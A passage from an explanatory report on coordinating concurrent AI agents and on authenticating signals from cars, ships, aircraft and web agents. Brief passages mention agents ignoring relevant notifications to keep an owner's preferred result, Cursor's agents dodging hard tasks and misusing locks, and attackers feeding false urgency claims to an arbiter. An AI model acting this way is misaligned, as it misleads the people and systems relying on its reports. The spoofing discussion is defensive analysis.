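CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, uses the language model's own judgment to avoid most of this waiting and repeated work:

1. CoAgent ranks the agents before they start. The final result must match what they would have produced by working one at a time in that order.
2. The agents work simultaneously, and their changes take effect immediately. When an agent reads something, CoAgent gives it the value that fits its place in the order, as far as the changes made so far allow.
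3. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the lower-ranked agent. That agent decides whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the steps that depended on the old value.
4. If changes to the same item arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent can undo them and apply them again in the right one. Each tool saves what it needs to reverse a change before making it.

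Some actions can't be undone, such as payments and outgoing emails. CoAgent holds these until all higher-ranked agents have finished.

The ranking also stops agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose *x* and *y* both equal 8. One agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and another *y* to half of *x*. If both were notified of every change, each correction would trigger another and the numbers would keep shrinking. Under CoAgent, the higher-ranked agent sets *x* to 4 and is not notified of later changes to *y*. The other agent sets *y* to 4, is notified that *x* has changed, corrects *y* to 2 and stops. The result is the same as if they had taken turns, with the higher-ranked agent going first.

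The ranking therefore works much like a right-of-way rule, since the lower-ranked agent has to adapt. Lyu and colleagues ran the canary example under each method:

| Method | Time | Canary's image | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 seconds | Correct | No conflict |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | Faulty | Neither agent noticed the conflict |
| Locks | 53.1 seconds | Correct | The agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and the release agent started again |
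| Optimistic concurrency | 63.7 seconds | Correct | The release agent lost about 32 seconds of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | Correct | The release agent replaced only the canary's image |

### Ten contested workloads

For a broader test, Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from a benchmark of office work and five from a benchmark of cluster management. The original tasks did not interfere with one another, so the team wrote a second task to conflict with each. Two agents then worked on each pair at the same time, in ten trials per method. A trial counted as correct only if the result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

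| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Token cost compared with one agent at a time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same | Only 13% of trials were correct |
| Locks | 1.04 times | Substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic concurrency | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | Correctness was within 5% of working one at a time |

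CoAgent came close to the 1.5-times speedup that agents reached without coordination, and far more of its results were correct. Two agents could not double the speed because each pair of tasks took as long as the slower one.

Lyu and colleagues designed every pair in these workloads to conflict, so the results show how the methods perform under heavy contention. If agents seldom needed the same data, locks and optimistic concurrency would add less overhead, and uncoordinated agents would fail less often. Each trial also involved only two agents.

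### What CoAgent assumes about agents

CoAgent's guarantee depends on three assumptions. Each agent must be able to complete its task alone. It must use only registered tools, which declare what they read and change, and must read each notification before acting again. It must also judge correctly whether a change matters and repair exactly the steps it affects.

The software can enforce much of the second assumption. An agent fills in a tool's form, and CoAgent builds the command from it, so the agent can't easily declare one item and change another. The declaration's accuracy still depends on the tool's design. Agents also lose their unrestricted command line, though this may not hurt their performance. In a separate test on 71 cluster tasks, a tool-building agent supplied 25 tools as needed. Agents with these tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an unrestricted command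 line. Lyu and colleagues think the tools helped by giving agents cues about what to check.

CoAgent lets each agent decide how to respond to a notification and cannot ensure that it decides well. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a notification was relevant. An agent could also ignore a notification because its owner prefers the old result. Relying on the agents' judgment may be acceptable when they all work for one company. It would be riskier for the two companies that share a price file, since each might gain from leaving its own change in place.

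### Rejecting one edit instead of a whole task

Optimistic concurrency performs much better if an agent loses only one edit in a conflict. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a program that gives every file in the agents' shared workspace a version number. When an agent tries to save, STORM checks whether any file the agent has read has changed. If so, it rejects the edit and returns the file's current text, along with a list of outdated files. The agent keeps the rest of its work and can adapt the edit.

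STORM also briefly reserves the file for the agent whose edit it rejected, so two agents don't keep invalidating each other's edits. In the configuration file example, the second agent would have received the new text and could have added its own line.

Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 software projects. A manager agent divided each project among up to four others. The table gives the average percentage of tests passed per project:

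| Model | One agent | Separate copies, merged later | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM beat separate copies with every model, which fits the trouble CooperBench's agents had working on separate copies. But it beat a single agent only with Sonnet. When Liu and colleagues counted all tests together, which gives large projects more weight, STORM came first with all three models. It therefore seems to help mainly on projects too large for one agent to finish. With Sonnet, it also cost about twice as much per percentage point as a single agent.

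### Twenty agents and one lock

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, first tried running many agents on one project by giving them equal status and having them choose tasks through a shared file protected by a lock. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin's fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, puts the output at one to three.

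One lock can have this effect. If each agent needs the lock for a fraction *f* of its working time, any number of agents together can do at most 1/*f* times the work of one. That limit would equal the output of two or three agents if each held the lock for between a third and a half of its working time.

The agents also misused the lock. Some held it too long, forgot to release it or failed while holding it. Others tried to take a lock they already had, or edited the file without one. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. A lock with a time limit would release the file after an agent failed, but it could expire while a slow agent was still working.

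Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency for edits to the file. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents began to make small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts of the project.

It worked better to separate the roles, so planners now divide the project into tasks, and each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code and reports back. Workers don't need to coordinate with one another. The system ran for a week and reached about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour.

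This system allows a small, steady number of errors. When Cursor required every commit to be completely correct, one mistake could stop the whole project as many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. A final pass can remove the remaining errors before release. This approach may suit a software project, but not payments or a live cluster, where a temporary error can do immediate harm.

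### Sixteen agents and many small claims

Anthropic had more success with claims in a project to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen agents claimed tasks by creating small text files in a shared folder. An agent might create "parse_if_statement.txt", work on that feature, merge its changes with everyone else's and delete the file. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git accepted one claim and made the other agent choose a different task.

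Several differences from Cursor's first system probably helped. Each task had its own claim, so agents did not all need the same lock. An agent that lost a claim could start another task instead of waiting. Git also settled competing claims automatically by refusing any update based on an outdated version of the project, so each claim was a lock that agents obtained through optimistic concurrency.

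The project also had hundreds of separate tests for the agents to work on, but when they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, they faced one enormous task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with an existing compiler and only some of the files with the new one, so that different agents could look for bugs in different files.

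The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could build a working Linux kernel. Carlini did not run the project without claims, so it is unclear how much they contributed to this success. Merge conflicts were still frequent, because agents claimed tasks and not the files those tasks affected. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a similar system for its coding product, with a shared task list and file locks that prevent two agents from claiming the same task. It recommends alternatives, such as a single session, when agents would edit the same file.

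### When either order is valid

Serializability rules out results that couldn't come from running the operations one at a time in some order, but it doesn't determine which order is right. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a cloud provider runs for a customer. One agent tries to delete the machine permanently, while another tries to replace it by deleting it and creating a new one.

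Suppose one agent is replacing a machine while another is trying to delete it. If the replacing agent deletes the machine first, the deleting agent's request fails because the machine is gone, but that agent keeps trying and eventually deletes the replacement. If the deleting agent goes first, the replacing agent finds no machine and creates a new one. Whether a machine exists at the end depends on the timing. Each result matches one of the two possible orders, so a system that guaranteed only serializability would accept both.

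When two agents' operations conflict, the provider's error message shows only that a request failed, so neither agent learns what the other is trying to do. CloudWeaver, a system that Li and colleagues are building, checks for conflicts before sending a request to the provider. If it finds one, it tells the agent which resource is involved and what the other operation is meant to achieve. The agent can then change its plan instead of retrying blindly.

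CloudWeaver's locks follow the structure of the cloud. An agent that creates a machine locks that machine completely but takes a weaker lock on the surrounding network, so other agents can create machines there too. An agent trying to delete the whole network has to wait. When a resource has limited capacity, such as a disk with two connections, CloudWeaver reserves one connection at a time without locking the disk.

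In a preliminary test, six Microsoft Azure operations took 33.0 seconds when run one at a time. Running them in parallel took 18.3 seconds, but one operation failed because two changed the same network at once. CloudWeaver completed all six in 25.6 seconds. The test did not include agents with opposing goals, such as deleting and replacing a machine. CloudWeaver could explain such a conflict, but the customer would still need a policy on which agent should prevail.

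The 2026 internet draft on inter-agent conflict, by Janz and colleagues, matches different remedies to different conflicts in communication networks:

| Conflict | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible together | One agent wants a mobile cell's data rate below 5 Mbps, another wants it above 8 | Refuse one request or apply a priority rule |
| Competing aims | One agent wants more bandwidth, another wants lower costs | Negotiate, set prices or weigh the benefits |
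| Dependent on order | Two agents change the same equipment | Make them take turns |
| Harmful side effects | One agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and another's power-saving feature cancels the benefit | Simulate both actions first or check their effects afterwards |

The last example shows a limit of locks and version checks. The two agents change different settings, so a system that checks only for overlapping changes would not detect the conflict. A simulation might detect it, if the simulation is accurate enough and finishes before the agents must act.

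Janz and colleagues also criticize a proposed design for network-management agents because it defines how agents connect but not how they resolve conflicts. They write that such a design "has left the interesting work undone". They recommend that agents exchange plans before acting and that the design start with a small set of remedies. The draft will expire on December 12, 2026.

### When the order of replies decides

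Software often settles contention in the order that requests arrive, even if nobody chose this rule. In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined the effect in simulated worlds where agents choose their moves at the same time. They set up eight situations with six agents each, then processed the same moves in all 720 possible orders.

When agents competed for a space and the software carried out their moves one by one, the same choices could lead to four different arrangements. The four other rules always produced a single arrangement. In practice, carrying out moves one by one could give an advantage to an agent with a faster model or a better network connection.

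Chen and colleagues also tested how well each rule let six agents get through a doorway within a time limit:

| Rule for competing moves | Agents that reached their goal | Agents that failed at least eight moves in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Reject them all | 31% | 69% |
| Process moves one by one | 90% | 4% |
| Give priority by a fixed ID number | 92% | 8% |
| Draw lots | 90% | 7% |
| Rotate priority | 89% | 8% |

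Rejecting every competing move is fair, but it can leave all the agents stuck, like cautious cars that all wait at a junction. Agents made similar progress under the other rules, including processing moves in order of arrival. The drawback of that rule is that it makes the winner arbitrary.

The agents in these tests followed simple scripts. In the usable records of 30 earlier runs with language models, no two agents competed for the same space. The tests show that order can determine the winner, but not how often this happens in practice.

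### Choosing a winner

Suppose one company's agent wants to make an urgent correction to the shared price file, while the other company's agent wants to change the layout. The choice of rule affects which edit succeeds:

| Rule | Likely result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | The edit that arrives first wins | It favors fast agents and early claims |
| Priority | The correction wins | Someone has to set the priorities, and less important work may wait indefinitely |
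| Arbitration | Both edits may succeed if they are compatible | It takes time, and the arbiter can make mistakes |

First come, first served is the easiest rule to enforce, because the system that stores the file can record when each request arrives without relying on what agents say. But agents may claim files before they need them, like drone operators who reserve airspace early.

Ranking tasks by priority works well when they clearly differ in importance. But if agents set their own priorities, each company has a reason to have its agents mark every edit as urgent. The two companies could instead agree in advance that price corrections outrank layout changes.

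A priority rule also has to settle ties. Breaking them by a fixed ID number always favors the same agent. A lottery is fair on average but can cause long waits. If the same four agents compete in every round, a given agent has about a 10% chance of losing its next eight draws, whereas taking turns limits each agent to three losses in a row.

Arbitration can preserve useful work from both sides of a conflict. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) describes how Cursor added it to a newer version of its system. Previously, workers that ran into a merge conflict usually overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. A neutral agent now resolves these conflicts for them. Combining code would not settle a disagreement between planners that keep reversing each other's decisions, so planners record their decisions in shared documents, and another agent reconciles any that conflict.

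Lin compared the old and new systems on rebuilding the database program SQLite, using the Grok 4.5 model for all agents. The old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor stopped it at around two hours. The new system produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Cursor had also changed how agents divided the work, split up oversized files and reviewed code, so the drop can't all be attributed to arbitration.

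Cursor had earlier removed an agent called the integrator, which checked and combined everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. The neutral agent handles only conflicts, so other work can continue. Arbitration is therefore more practical when conflicts are rare, and dividing tasks well helps prevent them.

An arbiter may have to rely on what agents tell it about their goals or how urgent their work is. Janz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can influence this information could steer the decision. Their draft requires systems to authenticate the agents, check that they have permission for the resulting action and keep records that people can audit.

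## Proving who sent a signal

Anyone with a suitable radio can broadcast a beacon in the standard format, and any program can put another company's name in a web request. An arbiter or a car's software therefore needs to check who sent a message before relying on it, and digital signatures provide a way to do this.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

The sender has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to others. Its software combines the message with the private key to produce a signature. Receivers can check the signature with the public key but can't use that key to make new signatures. If anyone changes even one digit of the message, the check fails.

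A public key alone doesn't show whose it is. A certificate is a short document, signed with an authority's own key, that links a public key to a holder or to a permission, such as permission to send car beacons. Receivers only need the public keys of a few top-level authorities, called roots, in advance. A root can certify another authority, which can certify a car, and the receiver checks each certificate in that chain.

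### One signed message between cars

IEEE 1609.2, from the engineering association IEEE, defines the format of signed V2X messages, and Europe's certificates have largely the same structure. Suppose a car is approaching the blind crossing at 30 m/s, and a second car is hidden behind the building:

1. The first car's software packages its Basic Safety Message with the time and a code for the type of service.
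2. It adds its certificate, or an 8-byte digest that identifies the certificate.
3. It signs the package with the matching private key and broadcasts it.
4. The second car checks that the certificate leads to a trusted root, has not expired, permits this type of message and is not on the list of revoked certificates.
5. It checks the message's signature with the public key in the certificate.
6. If every check succeeds, it accepts that an authorized device sent the message. Its warning software then decides what to do.

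The signature covers the certificate as well as the message. Otherwise an attacker could obtain a certificate for another car's public key and attach it to that car's messages.

### Bytes, computing and delay

Chen, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System*, give the size of a signed safety message as 212 bytes with the full certificate and 122 bytes with its digest. The signature takes 65 bytes and the digest 8, so more than half of even the shorter message is used to authenticate the sender.

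Cars save radio time by sending the full certificate in only one message out of five and a short digest of it in the other four. At ten messages a second, this takes 1,400 bytes a second instead of 2,120. But a car that has just come into range may receive four messages with digests before it gets the certificate it needs to check them. That takes up to 0.4 seconds, in which a sender moving at 30 meters a second travels 12 meters. If the message with the certificate is lost, the receiver must wait another half second.

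The calculations add little delay. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small general-purpose computer, signing a message takes 1.8 milliseconds and checking one takes 9.7, and the car moves 34 centimeters in the combined time. The number of messages is a bigger problem. Ten nearby cars send 100 messages a second, and checking them all would keep the Raspberry Pi busy 97% of the time. An Android device in the same study could check only 71 a second.

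The figure of 100 messages assumes one congested lane and 300 meters of road. On a six-lane highway with the same density, about 120 cars would be within 300 meters in either direction, and they would send 1,200 messages a second. The study counts a certificate check for every message, but a receiver can store certificates it has already checked. It can also check the messages that would trigger a warning first, and commercial V2X units often have dedicated chips for these checks.

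A large enough quantum computer could forge the signatures cars use now, but replacements may not fit in a V2V message, which can hold only 1,400 bytes by default. One replacement, ML-DSA-44, has signatures of 2,420 bytes. Chen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which authorities sign certificates with a more compact method, Falcon-512, and cars keep their current signatures. A message with a full certificate would then take 813 bytes. An attacker with a quantum computer could still work out a car's private key, but would have to do so before the certificate expired, normally within a week.

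### Twenty identities for one car

Cars change both their certificates and the identifiers in their beacons to make tracking harder. The certificates, called pseudonym certificates, contain no name or license plate. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the American design, in which a car changes certificates about every five minutes.

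An earlier pilot gave every five-minute period its own certificate. A car needed 105,120 a year and would have wasted more than 95% of them, since the average American commuted for less than an hour a day. The later design gives each car at least 20 certificates a week, all valid for the whole week, or about 1,040 a year. A car driven for an hour a day switches certificates 84 times a week, so it uses each one about four times. This reuse lets an observer link a car's trips within a week, but not from one week to the next.

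Because each car has 20 valid certificates at once, someone who steals one car's signing keys can pose as 20 cars, for example to fake a traffic jam. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Checking signatures doesn't help, because all 20 are valid. Giving each car fewer certificates would limit the attack but make honest drivers easier to track.

### Dividing what the issuers know

The organizations that issue certificates could also track drivers, so the American design divides the work among several of them:

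| Body | What it knows | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Location proxy | The network address of the car making a request | The encrypted request |
| Registration authority | Which car is requesting certificates | The finished certificates, which only the car can decrypt |
| Pseudonym certificate authority | The contents of each certificate | Which car gets it, and which certificates belong to the same car |
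| Two linkage authorities | One half each of the secret data that link a car's certificates | The other half |

The registration authority mixes requests from many cars before passing them on. In the trial system, it shuffled 10,000 requests or a day's worth, whichever came first.

A car doesn't have to create and send thousands of public keys. It sends one public key, *A* = *aG*, and a function *f*. Here *a* is the car's private key and *G* is a publicly known point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying *G* by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is impractical with ordinary computers. For certificate *i*, the registration authority calculates

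*Bᵢ* = *A* + *f*(*i*)*G*.

The certificate authority then picks a random number *cᵢ*, puts the public key *Bᵢ* + *cᵢG* in the certificate, and sends *cᵢ* to the car in encrypted form. The matching private key is *a* + *f*(*i*) + *cᵢ*, which only the car can calculate because only the car has *a*. The registration authority can't recognize the final key because it doesn't have *cᵢ*, and the certificate authority can't tell which keys came from the same car because it doesn't have *A* and *f*.

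Two of these bodies could still identify a car's certificates by combining their records, so Brecht and colleagues require separate organizations to run them. The design also can't stop someone who receives all of a car's messages from tracking the car by its reported positions, even when the car changes certificates.

### Revoking a car's certificates

A car may hold certificates for the next three years. Listing all of them would take 3,120 entries, so the system uses a shortcut. Each linkage authority starts with a secret number, or seed, for the car and calculates a new one each week:

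*s*(*i*) = *H*(*id*, *s*(*i* − 1)),

where *id* identifies the authority and *H* is a function that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. The two seeds for a week together determine a code in each of that week's certificates.

When cars report that another car is sending false messages, a misbehavior authority investigates. To revoke that car's certificates, it needs information from the certificate authority, the registration authority and both linkage authorities. It then publishes the car's two current seeds, and the registration authority stops issuing the car new certificates. Receivers use the seeds to calculate the codes in the car's certificates for this week and all later weeks, and reject any certificate that contains one. They can't calculate the codes for earlier weeks, so the driver's past trips stay private.

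Brecht and colleagues expect every car to have room to list at least 10,000 revoked cars, which takes about 400 kilobytes. If the system revoked 1% of 250 million cars, the full list would take about 100 megabytes. Cars with less storage would have to keep only the most relevant entries, such as those for nearby cars. A car continues to accept revoked certificates until it receives an updated list. In one simulation, a single roadside transmitter could spread a list across the Zurich area within a few hours because cars passed it on to one another.

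The main features of this design remain in the 2026 standards. Pseudonym certificates last a week, and an organization called the SCMS Manager publishes the list of trusted certificate providers in the United States. Europe's standard for requesting certificates has adopted the same method of generating keys.

### Why ships still send unsigned reports

AIS has no sender authentication. A receiver can detect transmission errors, but it can't check whether a report came from the ship it names, which leaves AIS open to spoofing.

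AIS reports have little room for a signature. A position report is 168 bits long, while a signature of the type cars use is 520 bits. Signing a report would make it about four times as long, and AIS channels are already crowded in places.

The newer VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) keeps the AIS channels and adds others with much more capacity. Engineers have proposed leaving the AIS report unchanged and sending its signature on one of the new channels. Older receivers could still decode the report, and newer ones could match it to the signature. Signing several reports together would save capacity but delay the check. Ships identify themselves openly, so each could use a single long-lasting certificate and would not need the pseudonym system that cars use.

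In late 2026, ordinary AIS reports are still unsigned. Installing VDES doesn't change this by itself, because ships also need keys, certificates and an agreed way to use them. Countries would have to decide who issues the certificates and whether to trust one another's issuers. Shipowners also keep radio equipment for many years, and the IMO has to approve changes to the required equipment.

During the transition to signed reports, an attacker could leave out the signature. Even if 90% of ships signed their reports, a crew that ignored unsigned ones would lose the AIS reports of one real ship in ten. Signatures would still help with ships known to sign every report, because a receiver could treat an unsigned report under such a ship's number as suspicious.

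### Signed Agent Cards and separate logins

If an attacker copies Riverside Hall's Agent Card and changes only the web address, a client that trusts the copy will send its bookings, and perhaps its API key, to the attacker.

If the card is signed, the client can detect a changed address. The same data can be written in several ways, so Riverside's software puts the card's data in a standard order with standard spacing and then signs the result. The client repeats the formatting and checks the signature, and the check fails if the address has changed since the card was signed.

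But the attacker could remove the optional signature or sign the altered card with another key. The client must therefore require a signature and separately check whether the key belongs to Riverside. The Agentic AI Foundation also warns that signing a card protects its contents but does not show that the organization behind the key is trustworthy. Version 1.0 of A2A specifies how to sign and check cards, and the official Python and JavaScript kits include tools for both.

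Agents also log in separately at each step. If Riverside's agent hires a caterer's agent, it uses its own credentials, so the caterer may be unable to verify which company originally ordered the dinner. When a task needs a credential partway through, the client should send it over a separate channel directly to the agent that needs it, so that the agents in between can't read it. A credential supplied for one step doesn't automatically authorize later steps.

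In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that A2A has no standard form of agent identity or record of delegation. The certificate behind a secure web connection links a key to a domain name, but not to an agent's developer or code. They propose an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. The paper presents the design and leaves performance tests for later papers.

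### Agents that sign web requests

Many agents visit websites where they have no account. They usually identify themselves by a name, which anyone can copy, or by a network address, which may belong to a cloud company with many customers. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets them sign their requests instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

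1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent adds that address, a signature and an expiry time to each request.
3. The website fetches the keys, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the check succeeds, the website can use the address as the agent's identity and allow, limit or block its requests.

The minimum signature covers the website's domain but not the page or the content of the request. Someone who captures a signed request can therefore attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Agents can reduce this risk by also signing the page address, the type of request and a digest of its content. A website can also ask for a one-time number in the signature and reject any repeats.

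Web Bot Auth has no revocation list. If someone steals a key, the operator can remove it from the published set, but each website may keep accepting the key until its saved copy of the set expires. An operator that a site has blocked can also start again at a new address. Starting again is harder in the V2X system, where only enrolled devices can get certificates.

The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group posted the current version of Meunier and Major's draft on September 1, 2026, and it will expire on March 5, 2027. Some companies already sign requests. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta's personal agent began signing requests around October 12, but signed few of them. Websites therefore can't treat an unsigned request as evidence of fraud.

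A signature from a service like Muse also doesn't identify the person using it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) notes that websites see the intermediary but not the user, so a site may have to block the whole service to stop one abusive customer. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against a single account, and reports that a coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF. As with car certificates, identification conflicts with privacy, because a lasting identifier would also let a site track an honest user from visit to visit.

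### Valid signatures on false messages

*Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares the web's new identity layer to knowing who is at the door but not whether to open it. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed part, but the contents can still be false.

Brecht and colleagues describe a car that reports its position 3 meters to the left of where it is, which could set off warnings in oncoming cars. Its signature and certificate would pass every check until the system revoked the certificate. Similarly, a car can sign an agreement to open a gap and then stay at its original speed.

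The American security design was based on the assumption that V2V messages would only warn human drivers. In its risk assessment, the main danger from false messages was that drivers would get annoyed and switch the system off. Häfner and colleagues expect vehicles to need further protection when they negotiate maneuvers and carry them out without a driver's approval.

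## False signals and how they are detected

AIS and TCAS accept messages from anyone with the right radio equipment. To deceive cars that check signatures, a sender also needs valid credentials. In A2A, an agent can exploit some weaknesses without breaking any rule in the specification.

### A tanker that may not exist

On November 22, 2026, an Iranian supertanker called the *Khat Shekan* appeared on MarineTraffic and other ship-tracking services, apparently starting to leave the Persian Gulf. By the next day, its AIS reports placed it beyond the US naval blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. According to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), analysts thought the position was very likely fake and that the ship might not exist. Several checks pointed that way:

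- The ship had no IMO number, which a real ship keeps throughout its working life.
- A search of the IMO database for its radio identity number found no ship in service.
- It had no recorded voyages before November 22.
- Several other tracking services and ship databases did not list it.

MarineTraffic also concluded that someone was spoofing AIS. Analysts suggested that Iran might be showing how much harder it could make oil shipments to monitor. Iran's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

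These checks work well against an invented ship but less well against a stolen identity. Tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil have used the identities of demolished ships, which have genuine numbers and long voyage histories. To detect this, an analyst has to find out that the original ship no longer exists.

A nearby crew can check an AIS report more directly, by comparing it with radar and what the lookout sees. A supertanker is more than 300 meters long and should appear clearly on radar. If AIS shows one but neither the radar nor the lookout finds it, the crew has good reason to doubt the report. A crew that trusted AIS alone might give way to a false ship on its starboard side and turn into the path of a real one.

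Radar also detects ships that send no AIS reports. The Maritime Executive's *Dark Transits of Hormuz and Spoofing Increase as Ships Avoid Omani Route* gives a July 2026 estimate that about 40% of traffic through the strait had "gone dark". Spoofing had resumed on July 9 after two quieter weeks. Analysts on shore, who rely heavily on AIS, disagreed on how many ships crossed that day, with one company counting 22 and another about 20.

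UKMTO, a British office that monitors threats to merchant ships, notes in *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) that its AIS traffic map leaves out ships that are not transmitting. Its August report marks five ships' flags as false, meaning the ships claimed registration in countries that had not registered them.

### Honest ships in the wrong place

A ship can also broadcast a false position without anyone tampering with AIS. AIS normally takes the ship's position from a satellite receiver. Jamming blocks the satellite signals, while satellite spoofing replaces them with false ones. If the receiver calculates the wrong position, AIS broadcasts it under the ship's real name, and signing the report would not correct the error.

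*Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that jamming around the strait was targeting the navigation systems of up to 1,000 ships a day in November, and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. In early August, UKMTO had found that reports of satellite interference were below their March peak and had considered physical attacks the greater concern.

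A plausibility check can detect a sudden false position, whatever its cause. A ship at 14 knots moves 72 meters in the 10 seconds between AIS reports. If its reported position jumps 5 kilometers in that time, its apparent speed is about 970 knots. The check can't determine whether the crew is lying.

Interference with satellite navigation usually affects every receiver in an area, so many ships' positions go wrong at about the same time. If only one ship's position is implausible, a deliberate false report or a faulty receiver is more likely. The crew can check their ship's position by measuring the distance and direction to a landmark with radar, which doesn't depend on satellites.

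It is difficult to show that interference caused a particular accident. In June 2025, the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz during a period of widespread interference with satellite navigation. The United Arab Emirates' energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgment, and it remains unclear whether interference contributed.

### False aircraft on TCAS

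TCAS is harder to deceive than AIS because it calculates distance from the timing of replies. A false aircraft appears at the wrong distance unless its reply arrives at exactly the right moment. For years, researchers who tried to fool real equipment could not get this timing right.

*On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) reports the first successful attacks. In tests inside a shielded enclosure, the attacks made certified aircraft equipment display false aircraft and issue resolution advisories. The distances of a simulated moving aircraft were typically accurate to about 125 meters.

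A real transponder waits a fixed time before replying, so a device that replies sooner can make a false aircraft seem closer than the device itself. The team's equipment could place a false aircraft right beside its target from up to 4.2 kilometers away. An airliner at a typical cruising speed covers that distance in about 16 seconds, and in the laboratory a false aircraft triggered a resolution advisory within that time in about 80% of trials. But an airliner cruising at 35,000 feet is more than 10 kilometers up, so this equipment could not place a false aircraft right beside it from the ground.

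An attacker outside the laboratory would also need a powerful transmitter, precise knowledge of the target's movements, and a way to tell the target's signals from those of other aircraft. Longo and colleagues did not attempt an attack outside the laboratory.

A second attack, which requires less skill, made TCAS stop issuing resolution advisories. On January 21, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, released an advisory on both weaknesses, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. It recommends that operators install ACAS X or a newer transponder to prevent the second attack, but lists no available mitigation for false aircraft. CISA considered both attacks unlikely outside a laboratory and knew of no real cases.

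Under ICAO's rules, a TCAS advisory overrides a controller's instruction. This is sensible when TCAS has detected a real aircraft, but it also means that a controller who sees no other traffic on radar can't cancel a false advisory.

Longo and colleagues favor two checks that each aircraft could make without waiting for others to upgrade:

- **Closing speed:** Movement slightly changes the frequency of a radio signal. The receiver can measure this change and compare it with the speed at which the other aircraft seems to be approaching.
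- **Vertical angle:** The receiver can check whether the signal comes from the reported altitude. To trigger a false instruction to descend, an attacker would then have to transmit from above the target.

Authenticating the messages would be a stronger defense, but nearly every aircraft would need new equipment. Until they all had it, an attacker could pose as an older aircraft that doesn't authenticate its messages, much as a false ship could leave out an optional AIS signature. The manufacturers that responded to the researchers acknowledged the attack but saw no need to act themselves, because it affects any equipment that follows the standard.

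### False alarms near Washington

Aircraft have received false TCAS alerts in flight, though apparently not from a deliberate attack. In early March 2025, aircraft near Washington's Reagan National Airport received ten false resolution advisories, and three aircraft broke off their landings. Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) wrote that the FAA had traced the alerts to a counter-drone system that the Secret Service had operated outside the agreed radio limits.

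Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the agency denied conducting such tests on March 1, the date it gives for the alerts. Whoever was responsible, the incident shows that stray radio signals can make crews maneuver to avoid aircraft that are not there.

The FAA found the source of these alerts afterwards by analyzing radio signals. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the FAA still had no defined way to detect all spoofing, jamming and similar threats as they happen. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations.

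### Signed falsehoods between cars

In their assessment of J3186, SAE's maneuver protocol, Monteuuis and colleagues also examined how a vehicle with valid credentials could abuse it. They identified 16 attacks and rated eight as high-risk, one as medium and seven as low. These are some of them, with the checks that the team proposed:

| Attack | Risk | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Send two vehicles to the same place at the same time | High | Look for parts of the maneuver that overlap |
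| Invent vehicles under several identities | High | Look for them with a camera |
| Refuse every request | High | Count refusals |
| Leave some requests unanswered | High | Look for evidence that the vehicle can send messages |
| Propose a speed far above the limit | High | Compare it with the map, road signs and nearby traffic |
| Propose a maneuver in a lane that doesn't exist | Medium | Count the lanes on the map or with a camera |
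| Claim to be wider than the lane | Low | Compare the width with the one in the vehicle's beacon |

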